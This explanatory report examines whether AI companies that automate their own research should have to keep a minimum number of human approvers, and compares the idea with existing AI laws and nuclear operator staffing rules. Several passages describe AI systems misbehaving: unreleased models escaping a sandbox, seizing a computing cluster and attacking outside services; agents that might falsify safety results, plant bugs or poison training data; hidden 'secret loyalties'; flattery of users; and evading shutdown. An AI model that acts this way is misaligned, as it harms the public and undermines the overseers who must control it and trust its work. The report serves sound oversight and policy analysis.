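# Minimum human staffing rules for AI companies that automate their own work

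## What a staffing minimum is and why AI companies might need one

A staffing minimum is a binding rule that an operation may run only with at least a set number of qualified people in specified roles. Airlines and nuclear power plants work under such rules. As of December 2026, no law appears to set a minimum number of people who must take part in building or releasing an AI model. Whether AI companies need such a rule has become a practical question because the leading companies now give much of their own research and engineering to AI systems.

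Suppose an AI company has automated most of the work on its next model. AI systems write the training code, run the experiments, compare the results and draft the memo that recommends release. Under a staffing minimum, the company could not go ahead on the memo alone. For example, two named engineers might have to approve the start of training, two security officers might have to authorise any copy of the finished model, and a safety lead might have to agree to the release. Each of these roles is a required post, and the person in it is the post-holder. If a post were empty, any operation that required its approval would have to wait until the company filled it.

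The example covers three sensitive operations, where misuse or failure could do severe harm: training a model, accessing its weights, and deploying it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run or alter it. Deployment includes internal deployment, meaning use within the company that built the model, which often begins months before any public release. At that stage the model can already help build its successor, and few outsiders know what it can do.

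Lawmakers could write a staffing rule in two ways. A prescriptive rule sets the means, such as two pilots in every cockpit or two people to approve each copy made of a model's weights. A performance-based rule sets the result and lets the operator choose the means, including the headcount. For example, a company might have to show that it would notice and stop an unauthorised training run within an hour, however many people that takes. Inspectors can check a headcount quickly, but they need a test to check a result. An AI company could also choose to use AI monitors, and if they passed the test, it could satisfy a performance-based rule without any people.

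Whether that outcome would be acceptable depends on the reasons for keeping people. One reason is that AI systems make mistakes and sometimes take actions nobody asked for, and people may catch them. The other is that staff can limit the power of a company's leaders. Leaders have always needed the cooperation of their staff, who could refuse instructions, leak information or quit, and AI labour removes that need.

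### How much of the work people still do

The imagined company has automated more of its work than real ones have, though perhaps not much more. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026. Before June, OpenAI's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices outside customers pay.

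How long an agent runs is a poor guide to who is in charge, though. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

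In October, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The lab had seen no significant speed-up in its progress at that point. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), by late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term means that AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors.

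By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude writes a far larger share of the code, 80% according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and over 90% according to The Decoder's headline. A company can evidently have AI write most of its code while people still direct most of the work, which a staffing rule that counted lines of code would miss.

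In the one good look outsiders have had, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company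 that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

These measures have no common unit. One counts hours of running time, another counts changes to code, and Anthropic's 26% depends on what the company means by "leading". In January the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, complained in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. That is still mostly true, so a regulator who wanted to set a minimum number of posts today would not know how many people do the work now.

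*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that would at least allow the companies to be compared on the same scale. It defines most of a lab's research and engineering as automated by AI agents once the lab would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. None of the published figures shows whether a lab has reached that point.

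### Faults that people might catch

In July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox, a closed environment for running code safely. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes the episode in its 2026 report on automated AI research. OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. People made those decisions, even though doing so set back their own research.

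Clymer and colleagues describe less dramatic faults that would be harder to find. An agent with goals of its own might falsify the results of a safety experiment, slip bugs into code, or plant dangerous material in the synthetic data that trains the next model. Most errors will be more ordinary, and for those the case for human checkers is less secure than it looks. Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, and expected it to be strictly better within the year, The Decoder reported. The company also found, looking back, that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. People had let all of those bugs through, but the automated reviewer would still have missed two thirds of them, so the finding favours using both more than dropping either.

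Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a way to think about the balance. To have oversight of AI research, in their definition, is to understand the process and to exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing what AI systems produce. The oversight gap is then a subtraction:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose a lab makes 1,000 changes a week that someone ought to check, and its reviewers properly check 900, leaving a gap of 100. If AI agents then triple the output to 3,000 changes and the reviewers still check 900, the gap grows to 2,100. A staffing minimum that forbade the company to dismiss reviewers would leave the gap at 2,100. A reliable AI tool that checked 2,000 of the unchecked changes would bring it back to 100.

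Automation can narrow or widen the gap, and Chan and colleagues describe how each could happen. It can free researchers to spend more time on oversight, and AI agents leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. But it also produces more work to check, and people may struggle to follow the results. It gives companies a reason to employ fewer researchers, which leaves fewer people to check the work. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that comes from working on it by hand. An early sign of this may be visible at OpenAI, where several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments have noticed falling attendance, and one has stopped holding them. Agents fix the problems instead, which saves researchers time, but fewer colleagues presumably see one another's experiments.

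Chan and colleagues list mandatory minimum levels of human involvement among the choices policymakers may face, but they don't say whether to adopt them. Under their framework, such a rule would protect human labour, which is one ingredient of oversight. It would not directly improve understanding, and it would not reduce the volume of work that needs checking. They also stress that a company with the capacity for oversight may still forgo it because of cost or negligence.

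The cost is real. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck, which The Next Web describes as a case of Amdahl's law: when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that do not speed up limit the whole. If human review takes a share *h* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

If human review takes a tenth of the time the work took before automation, the agents can make the whole process at most ten times faster, however fast they become. A law requiring that review would keep this limit in place and give the company a strong incentive to shorten each review.

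### Staff who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the argument from power in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which studies how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. They begin by noting that even dictators have long needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may balk at an order they think illegal or wrong. This keeps power somewhat spread out, whatever the constitution says.

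A leader who can replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader no longer has to persuade people to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not assume that AI systems will obey every order by default, and they expect public pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms. But leaders have reasons to push for obedience instead. In one of their scenarios, a lab builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management argues that these would hurt productivity and gets its way.

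Many researchers at an AI company currently need its strongest models to do their jobs. Once AI does those jobs, access may shrink to a few executives, who could then hold capabilities that nobody else suspects. They could also build in what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. Doing this today would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice, but there might be no colleagues left to notice if AI systems did the work. An executive could then have each generation of models pass the loyalty to the next, until governments and armies were using models that had it.

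The step about noticing matters most for staffing. If a scheme needs forty engineers, each of them has a chance to refuse or to talk to a journalist, and those chances disappear if AI can do all the work. Requiring companies to keep people in certain posts would restore some of them. A person in such a post could be worth having even if they never found a bug, provided that the chief executive could not train or copy a model without that person's knowledge and consent.

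This argument calls for caution because it depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when it appeared. IFP, which also lists concentrated power among the risks of automated research, calls its own scenarios speculative. The human check may also be weaker than the argument's first step implies. Forethought expects that employees would find it hard to stop a chief executive who demanded unrestricted access to a powerful model, even if they wanted to. In its summary, Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with secret loyalties, audit models for such loyalties, and build security that holds against senior executives. It does not list a minimum headcount among these remedies.

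An AI workforce that reliably refused bad orders would do more to stop them than a handful of human post-holders could. But the executives whose orders it should refuse also run the company that trains it, so they could retrain it to comply. They cannot retrain a person overnight, and a person they dismiss can still tell others about the order.

As AI improves, human checkers add less, so preventing errors becomes a weaker reason for a staffing minimum. Limiting leaders' power becomes a stronger reason, because each improvement reduces the number of people they need. Lawmakers concerned only with errors might sensibly let the minimum lapse once AI reviewers outperformed human ones, which is when it would be most needed as a limit on power.

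### Approval and assistance

The best-known demand for human involvement came in 2024, before most of this evidence. Scientists from several countries, including Turing Award winners, proposed a set of red lines for AI through a forum called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One was that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". Clymer and colleagues took up the proposal a year later, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and observed that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear.

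Requiring human approval is different from requiring human assistance. Approval can be just a signature, while assistance means that people do some of the work, so the work stops if they stop. Google DeepMind's 88% measures something like assistance, and it could fall to zero while a person still signed every release. The signer might by then be a rubber stamp, an approver who approves nearly everything without a check that could change the outcome. Clymer and colleagues' definition of an AI system that improves with little human help allows for "a handful of people with generic technical skills", so a company could also fill every required post with such people and have, by that definition, almost no human assistance.

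Their own first recommendation provides part of a criterion. Developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe, even after AI has taken over those processes, and should not rely on AI to assess the safety evidence unless they have compelling grounds to trust it. An approver who met that standard could catch errors, but the standard would not protect against a chief executive who understood every detail and approved every step alone. To guard against that, the law would have to require several approvers and stop the chief executive from replacing them at will.

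## Which operations would need a person, and what current rules require

A law that required several approvers would also have to list the decisions that need their approval. "Training" and "deployment" are too broad, since each covers thousands of mostly trivial choices. Five decisions carry most of the danger: starting a large training run, changing the data or the reward, resuming after a halt, letting the model work inside the company, and releasing it. Someone could also copy the weights at any of these points, but that risk has its own controls.

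### Five decisions in a model's life

A large training run occupies expensive computers for months, so senior people have to commit to it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. No incident prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Anthropic will extend it if its security and safety work is not far enough along by then.

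AI systems could prepare almost everything else for such a decision, including the training code, the small trial runs used to predict how the large one will turn out, and the paper that recommends going ahead. If no person had to agree, an agent with access to the computers could start a run that nobody had planned. But the company could also notice the run through its finance department, because spending hundreds of millions of dollars is hard to hide.

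Changes to the data or the reward cost less and are easier to miss. The reward is the score that determines which of a model's outputs training will make more likely. Engineers adjust it repeatedly during development, and AI systems do some of the scoring. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty at this step with a small set of training examples and without spending an unusual amount.

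Changes made in good faith can also go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The automated tests looked good and trial users liked the result, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, found that it flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The testers had no power to stop the release, so a rule that only required their presence would not have prevented it.

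OpenAI halted frontier training twice in 2026. The first halt, in August, followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also cited early evidence, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The second halt lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The monitoring also stops the work automatically, without an order, if it detects that a model has got online, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

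The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order to stop. If an engineer takes two hours to notice a problem and another hour to find a manager with the authority to stop the run, the model keeps running for three hours and 35 seconds after the problem starts. Automatic alarms can remove most of that delay, and a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed problem. A law therefore has little reason to require human involvement in stopping a run.

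Restarting is different because each idle day costs the company money and lets its rivals gain ground, and the people who judge whether the repair is good enough may be the ones who most want to get back to work. An agent able to restart its own job could also undo the halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards. The company would like these documents to become safety cases, meaning full, evidence-based arguments about risk, but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An AI system could write such a document in minutes, so someone other than its author would have to be able to reject it.

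OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. AI systems run many of the tests for the first review and monitor the model once it starts work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. If no person judged the results, a model with a hidden fault could begin writing the code for its successor and perhaps for the monitors.

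Release is the most widely observed operation. Customers and outside researchers start probing a new model within hours. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Without a person involved at this step, a model that still helps criminals with cyberattacks or weapons could reach millions of people. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests.

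Existing company procedures focus on release, where outsiders are best placed to catch a mistake. The case for requiring a person seems stronger for reward changes, restarts and internal use, which outsiders rarely see.

### When a signature counts as a decision

Suppose a law provides that a qualified person must approve each internal deployment. An AI system compiles 300 pages of test results, writes a two-page summary and recommends approval. The safety lead opens the summary and signs five minutes later. This satisfies a loose reading of the law, but not a strict one that requires the approver to examine the evidence and reach an independent conclusion. The signed form looks the same either way, so a strict rule would need further proof, such as a record of what the approver opened, asked and sent back.

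However, nobody can read 300 pages for every small change. Suppose a law requires two people to check every change a lab makes to its data and rewards. If both spend six hours a day checking, they have six minutes per change at 60 changes a day and 90 seconds at 240. Lawmakers would have to require more people as the number of changes grew or require checks for fewer kinds of changes.

AI laws usually rely on a computing threshold, which identifies dangerous models well enough but does not separate dangerous decisions about them from routine ones. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning (further training to adjust a finished model). Once a model exceeds that threshold, even the smallest later adjustment concerns a covered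 model.

A workable rule would probably list a few kinds of change that need a person's approval, such as any new reward for a model that will do the company's own research. The approver would have to see some evidence that was neither produced nor selected by the model under review. The operation would stay blocked until the approver agreed, so that silence or a vacant position could not count as consent.

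### What the law requires now

How close a rule comes to a staffing minimum depends on whether it requires a human, how many it requires, and what power it gives them. None of the rules and proposals below specifies a number of people for AI developers. They differ mainly in who must make the decision. The entries for the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills draw on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), which describes them as they stood on 4 December.

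| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must decide |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whoever the company chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; applies from January 2027 | Whoever the company chooses |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | The managers and staff to whom the company assigns each risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enacted in 2024; Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 | Two people, for biometric matches only |
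| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Bill | Nobody; the bill concerns data |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised since July | The company, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | A federal regulator, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The company, subject to limits and blocks by a regulator |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | The Secretary of Homeland Security, for a shutdown |

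SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law therefore covers internal deployment, which many earlier proposals did not cover. But a company whose chief executive made every such decision alone could comply by describing that arrangement truthfully. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not require a company to employ anyone in that role.

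OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document for both SB 53 and the EU code, shows how little the law requires. It says that when the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but that sentence doesn't specify who approves it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, gives recommendations, and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, for details of who decides on deployment.

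New York's legislature came somewhat closer to requiring particular staff. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have required each company's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. That is much weaker than requiring their consent before a training run starts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

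The EU code is the most relevant to staffing, though it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Signatories commit to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation, and to give the people responsible adequate resources, including staff. Because this rule is performance-based, each signatory sets its own headcount and must be able to defend it to the European Commission.

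Only Article 14 of the AI Act specifies a number of people. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, and requires their makers to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as when a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on the match until "at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

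That clause answers all three questions. It requires humans, it requires two of them, and either can block the action by declining to confirm. They must confirm separately, so the second person may not simply endorse the first one's opinion. A broad exception lifts the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and officials are most likely to use such systems in those fields. The clause also gives no protection inside an AI lab, because building a new AI model is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the Act largely exempts research and development that takes place before a product reaches the market.

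Still, the biometric clause shows that lawmakers can write a headcount for a decision that involves AI. That decision is easy to define, because a face match is a single event with a yes or no answer, and two people can look at the same pair of photographs. A change to a reward is harder to define because it isn't clearly a single event.

### The American bills

Congress has passed none of the proposals in the table. American AI legislation has largely stalled (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), though that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends that month, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

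The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the most useful bill for someone designing a staffing minimum, although it contains no staffing requirement. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it shortly after the Hugging Face attack. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own. If a company has a testing agreement with the government, evaluators could request its estimates of work completed without human review and the methods behind them, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

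The methods may prove more useful than the estimates, since one company might count a change as reviewed when an engineer clicked "approve", and another only when the engineer had run the code. The authority is weak because it only allows the government to request this information, and it applies only to companies that have agreements with the government, so a developer without one might never be asked.

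The FRONTIER Act began as a plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its July text resembles SB 53. A developer's framework would have to cover how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, and its "internal governance practices", which the company would design. The bill would not set any minimum for qualified staff at developers. It would require outside firms that want a licence to check the largest developers to submit the technical qualifications of the people they plan to use.

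The same text shows why vague wording about oversight could backfire. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention", and SB 53 has a similar clause. Neither defines "meaningful". After an attack, a company could point to the employee who had signed off on the model's task and argue that a human had overseen it, even if the sign-off was only a formality.

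Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The required decision-maker would then be a public official, which is an advantage over an employee because a chief executive could not dismiss the official. But an official who sees a model only just before release would be too late to decide on the reward changes and restarts.

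The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the bill in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Possible triggers include a model's attempt to evade shutdown, at least 10 deaths, or at least $100 million in damage. Companies would have to build the technical capacity to obey and could face fines of up to $20 million a day, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported. The bill focuses on a working switch, which a company could fully automate.

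### Who decides inside the companies

No law sets a minimum, so the companies choose their own approvers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. The Safety Advisory Group advised, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI began rewriting that framework in August 2026. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) names committees such as the AGI Safety Council to approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous capability. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

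Anthropic's version comes closest to a staffing minimum because it names two posts, the chief executive and another officer. But that officer can restrain the chief executive only if free to refuse without losing the job. Google DeepMind's framework uses a committee, which makes a secret instruction harder to carry out because more people share the decision, but the framework sets no quorum. Each company can also rewrite its policy. Under OpenAI's governance framework, for example, material changes are to go to a board committee for oversight, and the company is to publish them with reasons within 30 days of the update.

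Companies have also moved people into oversight without being required to. Constantin reported in November that Anthropic had in recent months transferred dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment (making models act as intended), security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. That shift is probably larger than any early staffing law would have required, but Anthropic could reverse it without anyone's permission.

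Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it in September, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model that followed the code perfectly would stop when a person told it to, but the company would still have to make sure a person was there to do so.

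### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains the most detailed legislative outline from the head of an AI company, with five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access, would work inside the companies. A speed limit would restrain recursive self-improvement. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the fifth principle would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching gains in safety and security.

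Amodei's proposed speed limit would only impose a delay. It would not require human work, even though his essay defines the danger by the absence of such work. The danger is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors, generation after generation, "without any human intervention and understanding". Amodei thinks that models cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let them. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to enhance the capabilities of future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.

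Suppose a company finishes such a model on 1 March and the law imposes a 60-day wait. The company's previous model can keep doing most of the research until 30 April, when the new one takes over. The new model may then do all of the work with nobody checking it, and the company will still have obeyed the speed limit. The wait would give people time to study the new model, and the other principles would give outsiders some reason to use that time, but the speed limit itself doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

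Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Research on how to train models more reliably can serve both safety and capability, so someone has to decide whether such a project is exempt.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would postpone it by about two weeks. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the first rests on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental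 improvement. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with limits on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait much more harshly. He supposes for the sake of argument that matters would reach a critical point after six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

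Both critics judge the proposal by how much time it gains. A staffing minimum would have to be judged differently, because it might slow research very little and still be worthwhile if the people it required could stop a bad decision. A 90-day wait followed by an unsupervised handover would not involve those people at all. The wait and the staffing minimum could be combined, for instance by ending the wait only when named people had examined the new model and agreed to its use.

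Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument with approval. Under such a law, California or New York could add required posts to the federal rules, and would have to decide how many people to put in them.

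## How nuclear regulators decide the number of operators

The United States has required a minimum number of licensed operators at nuclear plants since the 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, sets the number in a table. More recently it has also accepted a second method, in which a company analyzes the tasks at a plant to work out how many people it needs, then tests that number with crews in a simulator. For one new type of plant, the general rule would have required up to twelve operators at the controls, but the NRC agreed to a crew of three.

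### Who has to be there

The general rule is section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, part of the government's online edition of federal rules. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator at the controls at all times while a plant runs. Paragraph (m) sets how many licensed people each shift needs. It distinguishes operators, who work the controls, from senior operators, who may also direct them. When every reactor at a site is running, each shift needs at least these people:

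| Reactors | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two | One | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two | Two | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Three | Two | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Three | Three | 4 | 6 | 10 |

A site with one running reactor needs at least four licensed operators. One senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls, while the other two can be elsewhere on the site. If the reactor is shut down, the minimum falls to one senior operator and one operator.

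The rule sets extra requirements for a few risky moments. A senior operator must be at the plant during the initial start-up, refuelling and recovery from an unplanned shutdown. A person with a senior licence must directly supervise any change to the reactor core and have no other duties while doing so. An AI law that required a person to approve restarts and changes to rewards would follow the same logic.

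Some equipment other than the controls could also affect the reactor's power. Under paragraph (j), staff may use it only "with the knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. The operator therefore has to be present and can also veto the use of this equipment by colleagues elsewhere in the plant.

The licensing rules in eCFR require each operator and senior operator to hold a licence from the NRC. Candidates must pass an NRC examination that includes a test in a simulator of the plant, but they do not need a degree, according to the agency's evaluation of a new reactor design in NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021). To stay active, operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, according to eCFR. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before going back to work.

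The requirement for regular practice would suit AI companies, where researchers may lose their detailed knowledge of the code as agents take over the work. A law could require people in the required posts to run some experiments themselves every quarter. An examination would be harder to write, because no agency has yet defined what someone must know to approve a training run.

### Three Mile Island

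The table followed an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control room was staffed throughout, but the instruments led the operators to think that the valve had closed, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Studies by the NRC and the industry concluded that crews had to become better at recognising and diagnosing trouble. The NRC's first staffing remedy was therefore to require every plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by 1 January 1980. The advisor needed an engineering degree or its equivalent and would help the shift supervisor assess an accident. The rule containing the table of minimum staffing numbers followed on 11 July 1983, according to NRC guidance, and plants had until the start of 1984 to comply.

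The NRC had meant the separate advisor to be a stopgap until training and control rooms improved. In 1985 it let plants combine the role with that of a senior operator, and said it preferred this. But in 1989 the commissioners praised the advisor for providing "an independent engineering and accident assessment capability". In 1993, when most of the planned improvements were in place, the agency's staff still saw a need for the role.

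### From twelve operators to three

NuScale, an American reactor company, designed a plant in which one control room runs up to twelve small reactors. The NRC's staffing table covers at most three reactors at a site and two per control room. A separate clause requires a licensed person at the controls for each fuelled reactor, so the plant would have needed up to twelve. Most of them would have had little to do, since the design requires no action from operators in any of the accidents it must be able to withstand.

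In 2015 NuScale proposed a crew of six. To reach such a number, a company starts with a task analysis. For each task, analysts work out what a person must know, how long the work takes, how much time is available, and how many people are needed. They then assign the tasks to positions so that nobody has too much to do at once and colleagues can check one another. The company then tests this provisional crew.

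The NRC already had a method for judging such proposals, set out in *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005). The method concentrates on the conditions hardest for the crew. In August 2016, two six-person crews each went through three demanding scenarios in NuScale's simulator and met all the criteria. These results encouraged the company to try a smaller crew.

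In May 2019, NuScale tested two crews of three. It wrote new scenarios because the participants might have seen the old ones, which it had circulated internally and sent to the NRC. A computer drew tasks at random from a list of the most demanding ones, and the designers built the scenarios around them and added automation failures. In one scenario, a single event affected every module, and the crew had to shut them all down by hand. The participants had already completed 260 hours of classroom teaching and 120 hours in the simulator, and they received another 34 hours of training before the test.

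NuScale measured whether the crews finished their tasks in time, how hard they found the work, and how well they understood the state of the plant. It measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding and frustrating a job feels, scored here from 0 to 100.

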